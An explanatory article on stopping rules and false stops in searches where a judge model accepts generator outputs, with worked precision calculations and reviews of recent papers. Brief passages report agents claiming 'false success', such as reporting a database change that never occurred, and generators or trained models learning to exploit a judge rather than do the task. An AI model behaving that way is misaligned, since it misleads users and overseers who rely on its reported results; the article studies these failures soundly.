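# Stopping rules and false stops in searches steered by model judges

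## How a judge ends a search, rightly or wrongly

Many AI systems search for an answer by having one model, the generator, propose possible answers and a second model, the judge, accept or reject each one. The search ends when the judge accepts an answer or the budget runs out, and this condition is called the stopping rule. Sometimes the judge accepts a wrong answer, which ends the search, and the system logs it as a success. This is called a false stop, or false termination.

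*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind for proofs of olympiad mathematics problems. Three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model write 384 attempted proofs of a problem. Two of the versions then act as judges, each grading every proof eight times. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 grades are full marks. If no proof passes, the three versions receive up to 16 of the best-ranked attempts with the judges' criticisms and write 192 revisions. The search ends after the first round in which a proof passes, or after eight rounds if none does.

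Without the mathematics and the panel, the loop looks like this:

```
for attempt in 1 .. budget:
    candidate = generate(task, earlier attempts and verdicts)
    verdict = judge(task, candidate)
    if verdict is "accept":
        return candidate      # the search ends here, right or wrong
return nothing                # the budget ran out
```

A candidate is anything the generator produces for the judge to assess, such as an answer, a finished task or a model's response. The judge is a model that accepts, rejects or scores candidates. "Verifier" is a broader term that also covers unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should) and proof checkers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that a proof that passes a proof checker is guaranteed to be correct, whereas unit tests and model judges accept some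 wrong candidates.

Calling a candidate wrong requires a better check than the judge. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, call this check the oracle: a resource-intensive ground truth for which a less demanding verifier stands in during the search. They call a false stop a "false first acceptance". The oracle may be a person or just a model that takes more resources to run. In their protein-design benchmark, the structure predictor ESMFold screens the designs, and AlphaFold 3, which needs more computation, defines which were right. Moshkov and colleagues audited their judges by comparing them with a jury of three models from other companies: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge's published error rate is therefore relative to some reference, so it is worth finding out which reference was used.

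### A judge that is right 95% of the time

A judge's true positive rate is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Someone running the loop wants to know how far to trust an acceptance, which is measured by the judge's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all candidates that are correct.

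On a hard task, 2% of the generator's candidates might be correct. A judge with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% would sort 1,000 of these candidates as follows.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Wrong candidates | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The judge gets 950 of the 1,000 right, so "95% accurate" is a fair description of it. But it accepts 68 candidates and only 19 of those are correct, which is a precision of 28%. The trouble is simply that 5% of 980 is a bigger number than 95% of 20. With $T$ for the true positive rate, $F$ for the false positive rate and $\pi$ for the base rate,

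$$\text{precision} = \frac{T\pi}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)}.$$

The same judge has a precision of 68% when 10% of the candidates are correct, and 95% on an easy task where half are correct. A user can therefore learn very little about a search on hard problems from the judge's accuracy alone.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues prove in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025) that if the candidates are independent draws from the same pool, the probability that the first accepted answer is correct equals the judge's precision. On this task, 72% of the searches that end in an acceptance therefore end in a false stop, even though the judge accepts only 5% of wrong candidates. This happens because the judge accepts a candidate about once every 15 tries, while the generator produces a correct one about once every 50.

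Coverage is the chance that at least one of n candidates is correct, whether or not anyone recognises it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, splits the chance of success into the chance that the generator has produced a correct candidate and the chance that the system then selects it. Coverage leaves out the second factor and rises with the number of tries, so it can make a search look much better than it is.

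A judge's true and false positive rates can't be measured once and assumed to hold everywhere. Dorner and colleagues define both rates for a particular query and a particular generator. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a judge can have the same overall accuracy on the outputs of two systems but different true and false positive rates. Feedback makes this worse because the generator receives earlier verdicts, often with the reasons, and Hegazy and colleagues warn that it can then converge on candidates that exploit the judge's weaknesses. A false positive rate measured on isolated candidates may therefore underestimate the rate by the tenth revision.

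### Why a wrong acceptance is worse than a wrong rejection

If the judge rejects a correct candidate, the generator gets another try, which takes some time and compute. But accepting a wrong candidate ends the search, so the generator has no chance to replace it.

Moshkov and colleagues designed their panel around this difference. A false acceptance ends work on a problem with an invalid proof, and no later stage writes new proofs. A correct proof that the panel rejects stays in the pool with its high average grade. The generators will usually revise it in the next round, and it can still become the final submission if nothing passes. The panel therefore accepts a proof only if it receives 16 full marks out of 16, a rule that is bound to reject some good proofs.

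A false stop is also harder to notice than a search that runs out of budget, which fails visibly and may be investigated. It leaves the same record as a real success, and because the search is over, no later candidate can cast doubt on it. Finding false stops requires rechecking the accepted candidates with something better than the judge. Stroebl and colleagues did this for code by taking programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary unit tests and running them against a larger, hidden set of tests. They note that the errors would have been invisible if the ordinary tests had both picked the programs and scored them. Anyone deciding whether to believe a success rate can likewise check whether the judge that stopped the search also supplied the score.

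Wrong rejections do less harm than wrong acceptances, but they also lower precision. Suppose the judge in the table accepted only 10 of the 20 correct candidates, and still accepted 49 wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall only from 95% to 94.1%, but its precision would fall from 28% to 17%. Each time the judge rejects a correct candidate, the loop keeps trying, and most of the new candidates are wrong ones that the judge might accept. Reducing the false positive rate is still the better use of effort. If the original judge accepted 1% of wrong candidates instead of 5%, it would accept about ten wrong candidates along with the 19 correct ones, and its precision would rise from 28% to 66%.

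Sometimes trying again cannot help. Stroebl and colleagues mention that a verifier might reject every correct solution to a task, though they are unsure whether this happens in practice. The task may also be too hard for the generator. The base rate of correct solutions is then zero, so every acceptance is a false stop, and a bigger budget only makes a false stop more likely.

### Four ways to stop

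The loop in the pseudocode stops at the first acceptance. Dorner and colleagues call this rejection sampling, where the system returns the first candidate whose score clears a threshold. An easy task may take one try and a hard one hundreds, so the operator controls the amount of computation only indirectly, by moving the threshold. Running the tries in parallel is also awkward, because nobody knows in advance how many the search will need.

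Best-of-n sampling fixes the number of tries beforehand. The system draws n candidates, the judge scores them all, and the system picks the one with the highest score. The judge can't end this search early, so it can't cause a false stop, but it can still give a wrong candidate the highest score. Iyengar explains that the result therefore depends on how often the judge is right among its very highest scores, which may be more or less often than across everything it would accept. Moshkov and colleagues use this method to choose between finalists. Each version of the generator can contribute one accepted proof, each finalist gets 48 fresh grades, and the one with the best average goes to the competition.

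A search can also end because its budget of tries, tokens, hours or dollars runs out. The judge normally plays no part in that stop, but someone still has to decide what the system returns. In the accept-or-reject version that Iyengar analyses, the system returns nothing and the attempt counts as a failure. The olympiad system submits its highest-ranked proof even though the panel never accepted it. Moshkov and colleagues report their development scores both with and without these fallback proofs, which is good practice because a combined total would not separate proofs the judges accepted from those submitted only because the budget ran out.

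Abandonment means ending a run that looks hopeless while there is still budget left. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a small monitor for coding agents, which are systems in which a model edits files and runs commands to complete a task. After step 5 and every three steps after that, the monitor reads the agent's last three actions and their results, and ends the run if its failure score reaches a threshold. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts failure from the agent model's internal activations. In *BAGEN* (2026), the run ends when the agent's own model estimates that it can no longer succeed within the budget.

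A judge can also be wrong about whether to abandon a run. Liang and colleagues call it a "false kill" when the monitor ends a run that would have succeeded. *BAGEN* calls the same error a "false abort", and uses "false continue" for letting a doomed run go on. A false kill loses a right answer, rather than returning a wrong one as a false stop does. It is just as hard to detect, because nobody can see how the run would have turned out. Liang and colleagues get round this by first collecting complete runs, then working out where the monitor would have ended each one.

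Products combine these rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command that keeps the agent working until a condition holds. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn, a small separate model reads the condition and the conversation and judges the condition met, not yet met, or impossible. "Met" is a first acceptance and "impossible" is an abandonment. Users can add a limit such as 20 turns, but they write it into the condition as text, so the same model has to judge whether the limit has been reached. That model can't open files or run commands, so if the agent reports that the tests pass, the model has only that report to go on. OpenAI offers a similar feature in its coding agent, Codex, and advises users to specify how the agent should validate its progress and when it should stop.

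Other agents have no separate judge, so the model that does the work also decides when it is done. This can produce what *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) calls a "false finish", in which an agent does most of the task but exits before satisfying the hidden tests. It can also produce what *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls a "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's state contradicts the claim. For example, the agent may report a database change that never took place.

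### What the verdict controls

In best-of-n sampling, the judge's verdict determines which candidate the user receives. The user usually sees none of the others, so a wrongly chosen answer looks like any other reply.

In an agent's task loop, the judge's verdict determines when work stops. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) separates choosing the next action from deciding that the agent has done enough. It lists some flimsy grounds on which systems make the second decision, such as a DONE message from the model, a checklist marked as approved, a long answer, or a critic model that finds the result plausible. A false stop leaves the task unfinished, and whoever relies on the result next may not know.

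Automated red-teaming searches for inputs that make a target model misbehave, and the judge's verdict determines which attempts count as successes. A "correct" candidate here is a response that really is harmful, and a false positive is a harmless response that the judge marks as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a common way of counting, "Top-1", in which one positive verdict among K responses makes the whole attempt a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that drawing more responses raises the chance that one of them triggers a false positive.

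In reinforcement learning, a judge's acceptance can end an episode (a single attempt at a task) and trigger the reward. Training then makes the rewarded behavior more likely, so a false stop changes the generator itself. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained on an imperfect verifier's feedback may become better at passing the verifier's checks than at doing the task.

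## Calculating how often a search stops on a wrong answer

Precision describes a single acceptance. Someone running a search also needs to know how often it will end in an acceptance, how often the returned answer will be right, and how a bigger budget changes both. Three rates and the number of tries determine all of these.

In this section, $p$ is the base rate, $t$ is the judge's true positive rate and $f$ is its false positive rate ($\pi$, $T$ and $F$ in the previous section). $N$ is the largest number of tries the budget allows. We assume for now that the candidates are independent and that the three rates stay the same from one try to the next. The running example is a hard task with $p = 0.02$, a judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, and a budget of $N = 50$.

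### From one try to a whole search

On any one try, the judge can accept in two ways. The generator produces a correct candidate and the judge accepts it, with probability $tp = 0.018$, or the generator produces a wrong candidate and the judge accepts it anyway, with probability $f(1-p) = 0.049$. The chance of an acceptance is the sum,

$$s = tp + f(1-p) = 0.067.$$

The search is still running after $N$ tries only if the judge has rejected all $N$ candidates, which has probability $(1-s)^N$. So

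$$P(\text{stopped by try } N) = 1-(1-s)^N = 0.969.$$

To stop on a correct answer at try $i$, the judge has to reject the first $i-1$ candidates and then accept a correct one. That has probability $(1-s)^{i-1}\,tp$, and adding it up over all the tries gives a geometric series:

$$P(\text{correct stop}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-s)^{i-1}\,tp = \frac{tp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right) = 0.269 \times 0.969 = 0.260.$$

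Out of 1,000 such searches, about 969 report success, but only 260 of those have a correct answer and the other 709 are false stops. The remaining 31 run out of budget. Coverage, $1-(1-p)^N$, is 64%, so a search that made all 50 tries would usually produce a correct candidate.

Here is the same task and judge with different budgets.

| Tries allowed | Reports success | Correct stop | False stop | Coverage |
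|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 13.4% | 36.6% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 96.9% | 26.0% | 70.9% | 63.6% |
| 200 | 100.0% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 98.2% |

Going from 50 to 200 tries raises coverage from 64% to 98% but adds less than one percentage point of correct answers. The share of correct stops cannot exceed $tp/s$, here 27%, a limit Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) earlier reported the same pattern for majority voting and reward models, which stopped improving before 100 samples while coverage kept rising to nearly 100%.

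The ceiling also limits how much a weak generator can gain from retrying. Stroebl and colleagues point out that if a stronger model's single-try accuracy exceeds the weaker model's precision after judging, the weaker model cannot catch up however many times it retries. A model that solves the example task 30% of the time on its first attempt beats this search no matter how long the search runs.

False positives reduce the number of correct answers much less when the budget is small. With ten tries, a search using a judge with the same $t$ and no false positives would return a correct answer 16.6% of the time, compared with 13.4% here. With 50 tries, the figures would be 59.7% and 26.0%. But the ratio of correct stops to false stops is 18 to 49 in every row of the table. If a false stop does more than about 37% as much harm as a correct answer does good, this search does more harm than good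 at every budget, even if the computation is free.

### Why the first acceptance is no worse than a later one

It is natural to suspect that a search which grabs the first acceptable answer gets a worse answer than one which looks at all 50 candidates. With yes/no verdicts and fixed error rates, that suspicion is wrong. The result of Dorner and colleagues, that the first accepted answer is correct with a probability equal to the judge's precision, takes one line to derive. If the search stops at try $i$, the chance that its answer is correct is

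$$\frac{(1-s)^{i-1}\,tp}{(1-s)^{i-1}\,s} = \frac{tp}{s}.$$

An accepted answer has a 27% chance of being correct whether the search accepts it on the first try or the fiftieth, because earlier rejections carry no information about the next candidate.

A patient search makes all 50 tries and returns one of the accepted candidates at random. Iyengar's proof treats this random pick as the first accepted candidate in a shuffled list. Shuffling independent draws from the same pool doesn't change their statistics, so the patient search also returns a correct answer 26.0% of the time. The stopped search makes $(1-(1-s)^N)/s$ tries on average, a formula that *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives for any generator and judge with a capped budget. In the example, that is 14.5 tries instead of 50.

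So anyone who distrusts a result because the search stopped at the first acceptance should ask for the judge's precision on that task. Continuing the search would not compensate for low precision unless the system had another way to tell the accepted candidates apart.

### Easy, hard and impossible tasks

The same judge with the same budget of 50 gives very different results as the base rate changes.

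| Base rate | Reports success | Correct stop | False stop | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| 0.02 | 96.9% | 26.0% | 70.9% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 92.3% | 0% | 92.3% | 0% |

Reported success, the first column after the base rate, falls only from 100% on a task the generator solves half the time to 92% on one it never solves. The search would therefore report success on about 92% of a benchmark made up entirely of tasks the generator can't solve.

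Aksu rewrites the precision formula in terms of odds, which makes it easy to work out what a better judge would buy:

$$\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{wrong}}\bigg|_{\text{accepted}} = \frac{t}{f}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by $t/f$, whatever the task. In the example, $t/f$ is 18 and the odds before judging are 1 to 49, so the odds after an acceptance are 18 to 49. A precision of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which requires $t/f$ to be 441. If $t$ stays at 0.9, $f$ must fall to about 0.2%, roughly one twenty-fifth of its original value.

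With the stricter judge, the search reports success 64% of the time instead of 97%. But 57% of searches end on a correct answer, up from 26%, and false stops drop from 71% to 6%. An operator who looked only at the reported success rate would conclude that the stricter judge had made the system worse.

### Where early stopping does distort results

The crudest error is to count every acceptance as a success, which raises the apparent success rate in the example from 26% to 97%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a judge scoring one answer per question, the raw acceptance rate overstates accuracy when true accuracy is low and understates it when true accuracy is high. The acceptance rate equals true accuracy at $f/(f+1-t)$, which is 33% for the example judge. At $p = 0.02$ the judge accepts 6.7% of candidates, so the acceptance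 rate is more than three times the true accuracy even on a single try, and a search with retries gives the judge up to 50 chances to accept a wrong answer. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) applies the precision formula to reports of security flaws, where a crash or a model's judgment likewise doesn't prove that the reported flaw is real.

Lee and colleagues correct the raw rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, $\hat p = (\hat s - f)/(t - f)$, where $\hat s$ is the observed acceptance rate. The formula also works for stopped searches if $\hat s$ is the total number of acceptances divided by the total number of tries, rather than by the number of searches. The 1,000 example searches would produce 969 acceptances in about 14,460 tries, a rate of 6.7%. The formula then gives a base rate of 2%, and the precision is $t\hat p/\hat s$, or 27%. An error of one percentage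 point in the false positive rate, $f$, is enough to make this estimate useless. If the operator believed that $f$ was 4%, the precision calculated from the same log would be 42%, and at 6% it would be 11%.

Hard tasks also end in false stops more often than easy ones, so the errors are concentrated in the tasks where a success would be most impressive. Retrying strengthens this effect. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, gives the example of an agent that succeeds with probability 0.9 on half its tasks and 0.1 on the other half. After one attempt at each task, 90% of the unsolved tasks are hard ones. Huang assumes a perfect verifier, but with an imperfect judge, this shift toward hard tasks makes late acceptances less trustworthy than early ones.

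Suppose half of the tasks have a base rate of 0.5 and the other half are impossible. With the example judge, 86% of acceptances on the first try are correct. This falls to 45% on the fifth try and 4% on the tenth, because by then the searches on nearly all the solvable tasks have stopped. The proof above still holds within each task, but the mix of tasks still being searched changes from try to try. Cutting the budget from 50 tries to 10 here reduces false stops from 49% of all searches to 23%, and lowers the share of correct answers by only a tenth of a percentage point. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of false positives grew with the number of attempts on programming tasks, and they give the same explanation, since most of their tasks were either easy or very hard.

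In the olympiad proof system, proofs accepted late also tended to score lower than those accepted early, though the evidence comes from only a few cases. Moshkov and colleagues ran four versions of their search on 30 problems and had a separate jury score the accepted proofs out of 7. Proofs accepted in the first round averaged between 6.7 and 7 points in every version. The last problem to gain an accepted proof added 0, 1 and 3 points in three versions and 7 in the fourth.

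False stops also make correct answers seem to take fewer tries than they do. With no cap on the budget, a search takes an average of $1/s$ tries, or about 15, to reach an acceptance. Each correct answer takes an average of $1/(tp)$ tries, or about 56, with or without a cap. A team that divides its computing bill by the number of reported successes will therefore underestimate the cost of a correct answer by a factor of almost four.

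A lenient judge can also hide the point at which retrying stops being worthwhile. Huang reanalysed four recorded runs of the coding agent OpenHands on each of 500 software tasks, treating the benchmark's verdicts as correct. The first attempt cost $0.70 per completed task. Allowing a second attempt cost $3.02 for each additional completion, a third $6.96 and a fourth $10.14, because the remaining tasks were increasingly the hard ones. With the example judge, the average number of tries per additional acceptance never exceeds $1/f$, or 20, even when every remaining task is impossible. If the cost per success stays flat as the budget grows, it's worth checking whether the late successes are real.

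Stopping also forgoes the candidates that later tries would have produced. In about half of the example's false stops, the unused tries would have produced at least one correct candidate. That loss matters only if something could have identified the correct candidate. A yes/no verdict can't, but a score might if the judge is right often enough among its very highest scores, and a later check by a person or a test suite could do better still. A longer search helped on Problem 6 at the 2026 olympiad. No acceptance had ended work on the problem, so Moshkov and colleagues let the search continue after the contest. After more than eight hours, it found a proof that independent mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7, compared with 1 for the submitted proof.

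An accepted answer often becomes the input to something else. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, consider a chain of $n$ steps in which the system retries each step until the judge accepts, and one wrong acceptance ruins everything after it. If a fraction $q$ of acceptances are wrong at every step, the chain fails with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. Even the easy task in the table, with a precision of 95%, has a 42% chance of failure over ten steps. To check how errors compound, Zhao and colleagues ran unverified 16-step arithmetic chains on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They had measured an error rate of 4.9% per step, which predicts that 45% of chains succeed, and 51 out of 100 did.

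Stroebl and colleagues note that developers build training datasets for reasoning models by sampling answers until a verifier accepts one, so wrong answers that the verifier accepts enter the dataset labelled as correct. For tasks like the running example, 73% of the answers in the dataset would be wrong.

### When the rates are not fixed

The formula applies to a single task. Putting a benchmark's average base rate into it makes the search look better than it is, because very easy tasks can't make up for very hard ones. As long as the judge accepts correct candidates more readily than wrong ones, the share of correct stops is a concave function of $p$, which rises steeply at first and then flattens out. In the mixture of half solvable and half impossible tasks, the average base rate is 0.25, for which the formula predicts a correct answer in 86% of searches, while the true figure is 47%.

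Calculating coverage from an average success rate also overstates it. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give a coverage of 96%. The measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Variation in the false positive rate alone has the opposite effect. Suppose the judge in the running example made no false positives on half of the tasks and accepted 10% of wrong candidates on the other half. The average false positive rate is still 5%, but correct stops rise from 26% to 38% of searches and false stops fall from 71% to 42%. All the false stops occur on the second half of the tasks, where 84% of searches end in one.

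In practice, the rates vary together. Iyengar found that a model judging software patches was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones. Using its average false positive rate would overstate false stops on the hard issues and understate them on the easy ones. Where there is enough labelled data, it is safer to apply the formula to groups of tasks of similar difficulty and average the results than to average the rates first. Even these groups can be too coarse, because the share of wrong samples can vary within a single task. Zhao and colleagues found that it differed sharply from one step of the same arithmetic chain to another.

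Candidates from one generator are often near-copies, which breaks the independence assumption. If all 50 candidates are identical and get the same verdict, the search is no better than a single try, and the $N = 1$ row of the first table applies. With partial copying, the results fall between those for a single try and those for 50 independent ones. The search reports success less often than the formula predicts, and coverage is also lower. Repeated verdicts on the same candidate are correlated too, so asking the judge again may help less than independent checks would.

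Feedback is harder to handle because it can change both $p$ and $f$ during the search. The precision of an acceptance at try $i$ then depends on the odds $tp_i / \big(f_i(1-p_i)\big)$, where $p_i$ and $f_i$ are the rates at that try. If $f_i$ grows faster than the odds of a correct candidate, later acceptances are less likely to be correct, and the cancellation in the proof no longer holds across tries.

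A cautious option is to cap the total risk. The chance of a false stop anywhere in the search is at most the sum of the chances at each try, so it is at most 5% over 50 tries if $f_i$ never exceeds 0.1%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* stresses that a bound of this kind has to hold at every check, which is a stronger requirement than a good average on a static validation set. The 0.1% figure is only a design target if the operator can't defend it for the candidates that feedback produces.

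## Choosing when to stop best-of-n sampling

The calculations so far assumed a judge that only accepts or rejects. Many judges give a score instead, such as a mark out of ten or the output of a reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer). With scores, an operator can choose between two of the earlier stopping rules: rejection sampling, which returns the first candidate to clear a threshold, and best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n candidates.

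### The slope that limits both methods

Each threshold gives the judge a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, and raising the threshold lowers both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots $t$ against $f$ for every threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the judge accepts nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything and both rates are 1. Dorner and colleagues define the curve for one task and one generator as the highest $t$ available at each $f$.

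An acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by $t/f$, which on the plot is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the chosen point. As the threshold rises, the point slides down towards the origin, and $t/f$ approaches the slope of the curve itself at that corner. If that slope is $m$ and the base rate is $p$, the precision of rejection sampling approaches

$$\frac{mp}{mp + (1-p)}.$$

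Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n approaches the same limit as n grows. When n is very large, the highest score nearly always comes from the extreme top of the range, so only the strictest part of the curve matters. The one exception is a judge that scores some correct answers above every wrong one. With such a judge, both methods approach 100% accuracy.

Two hypothetical judges show how much this slope matters. At their original thresholds, both have the same rates as the running example, and the task again has a base rate of 2%. Judge A gives its top score to 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so it can become stricter only by rejecting some of those answers at random. Judge B's scores still distinguish correct answers from wrong ones near the top of its scale. The last column gives the accuracy of best-of-n with the same number of samples, assuming the curve is straight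 between the listed points.

| Judge and threshold | $t$ | $f$ | Average tries | First acceptance correct | Best-of-n correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 90% | 5% | 15 | 27% | 17% |
| A, stricter | 18% | 1% | 75 | 27% | 27% |
| B, original | 90% | 5% | 15 | 27% | 21% |
| B, stricter | 60% | 0.5% | 59 | 71% | 52% |
| B, strictest | 40% | 0.1% | 111 | 89% | 69% |

At 15 tries, rejection sampling gives identical results with the two judges. Further sampling does not improve accuracy with judge A, but more than triples it with judge B. An operator who had tested only lenient thresholds could not tell which judge was in use.

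Dorner and colleagues prove this in general. Results at small budgets depend on the top right of the curve and results at large budgets on the bottom left, and one can infer little about either corner from the other. Without further assumptions, almost any record at small budgets is compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or of 100%. Even if the curve is concave, meaning that candidates with higher scores are always at least as likely to be correct, rejection sampling that has improved steadily so far may gain nothing more or may become perfect. Extrapolating a scaling curve therefore cannot replace labelling some very high-scoring candidates.

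### Why a threshold makes better use of the same samples

In the table, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-n in every row. Dorner and colleagues prove that this holds for any concave curve if the two methods use the same number of samples on average. Best-of-n keeps sampling after it finds an excellent candidate, and it returns a poor one if none of the n is good. Rejection sampling uses fewer tries on lucky searches, which leaves more for unlucky ones. The advantage disappears at very large budgets, where both methods reach the same limit.

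If the curve is concave, best-of-n also never gets worse as n grows. It can get worse only if answers in some high score range are wrong more often than answers in a lower range, for instance because the judge overrates a particular kind of polished mistake.

The comparison is between averages, but some searches take too long for a system that has to answer within a fixed time. At judge B's strictest threshold, the average search takes 111 tries, and one in twenty takes more than 330.

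The threshold can also push the output far from what the generator would normally produce. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, study searches in which the operator limits this departure. By their measure, the departure under plain rejection sampling equals the average number of tries, so if the judge accepts one candidate in 15, the search exceeds any limit below 15. They propose a variant that stays within the limit by sometimes returning a candidate the judge rejected. In their analysis and experiments, methods of this type suit tight limits and best-of-n suits loose ones.

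### Tests on mathematics problems

Dorner and colleagues tested their theory on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. Models from the Qwen3 and Llama families wrote and judged the answers. The judge reasoned about each answer and marked it from 0 to 10, and the score was the average of five marks.

For a few questions, they collected and scored 1,000 answers, estimated each judge's ROC curve, and used it to predict the accuracy of both methods. The predictions matched the simulated searches very closely. On one GSM8K question, best-of-n accuracy was almost the same for every judge up to three samples, then differed between judges. Because the curves and the simulated searches used the same 1,000 answers, the match confirms the formulas but doesn't show that a curve measured on old answers will predict accuracy on new ones.

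Rejection sampling often stopped after a few tries, even when the threshold was the maximum score. To simulate longer searches, the researchers had to reject some of the top-scoring answers at random, which uses more samples but doesn't improve accuracy. Judge A has this problem, which is likely to be common among judges that score on a coarse scale and often give the maximum score.

The theorems cover one question at a time, so the researchers also ran both methods on the full test sets. They limited rejection sampling to 25 tries per question and counted the question as wrong if no answer passed. Rejection sampling was more accurate for the same average number of samples, but best-of-n caught up at larger budgets. On GSM8K, judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at small budgets but not at larger ones, so a team that compared them on only a few samples might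 have concluded that they were interchangeable.

The reliability of picking the highest-scoring answer also varies by subject. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak judges into one. Picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that an accept-or-reject judge had passed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, picking the highest Weaver score gave about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single accept-or-reject verdict.

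### When another try costs more than it gains

Stroebl and colleagues argue that an imperfect verifier limits what resampling can achieve, however many samples are drawn. They had models write programs for two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the ordinary unit tests as the judge and the extended tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to decide whether a program was really correct. Most models wrote 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

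The extended tests also had errors. On 28 MBPP tasks, every program that passed the ordinary tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. The researchers traced most of these failures to a fault in the extended tests and dropped the tasks. Much of the remaining effect came from tasks with poor ordinary tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, less than 90% of the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct.

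They then asked how many tries a search should allow if wrong programs do harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a false stop lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and a search that found nothing scored 0. Computation lost no points. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted, and across their settings it was often below ten. If the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero tries. The exceptions were the Code Llama and Command models, which had a much higher best limit at low penalties. The researchers could not explain why.

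This seems to conflict with Iyengar's proof that the success rate never falls as n grows. The parameters that Stroebl and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval show how both can be true. In their simplified model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each try, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 100 tasks, this gives the following results.

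| Tries allowed | Correct | False stops | Score at cost 1 | Score at cost 2 | Score at cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 44.9 | 33.9 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 17.2 | 47.2 | 30.1 | −4.3 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 46.1 | 25.1 | −17.1 |
| 10 | 71.4 | 28.0 | 43.4 | 15.4 | −40.6 |
| No limit | 71.6 | 28.4 | 43.2 | 14.9 | −41.9 |

The number of correct answers in the table rises with each additional try, as Iyengar's formula requires. But the third try adds only 2.8 correct answers and 3.9 false stops, so if a false stop is given the same weight as a correct answer, the best limit is two tries. If a false stop has a weight of 2 or 4, the best limit is one try, and above about 5 it is better not to run the search.

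A single task with fixed rates has no such turning point, because correct and false stops grow in the same proportion as tries are added. The easy tasks here produce about 27 correct stops for every false one, so trying again is worthwhile unless a false stop does 27 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. On the hard tasks, which produce three correct stops for every five false ones, even the first try does net harm if that ratio is above 0.6. A limit of one or two tries is a compromise for an operator who can't tell easy tasks from hard ones. Anyone who can predict which tasks are hard would do better to skip those and keep trying on the rest.

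### Two quantities called the false positive rate

Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives, while Iyengar reports that false positive rates rise with the generator's capability. Both are right, because they measure different things.

Iyengar uses the false positive rate, the share of wrong candidates that the judge accepts. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, this rate rose almost perfectly in line with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues instead measured the share of accepted candidates that are wrong, which is 1 minus the precision.

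Assume, purely for illustration, that Vicuna-7B writes a correct program 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85% of the time, and that the tests accept every correct program. For 1,000 programs from each model:

| | Vicuna-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong | 900 | 150 |
| Wrong but accepted | 13.5 (1.5%) | 46.5 (31%) |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 5% |

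A wrong program from GPT-4o is about 20 times as likely to pass, but GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. They may pass more often because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. For example, a program may handle every ordinary input but fail on an empty list, which the ordinary tests might not include.

Anyone who upgrades the generator therefore needs to measure the judge again. Suppose a new generator raises the base rate in the running example from 2% to 20%. If the judge's false positive rate stayed at 5%, precision would be 82%. If the new generator's mistakes were harder to spot and the false positive rate rose to 15%, precision would be only 60%.

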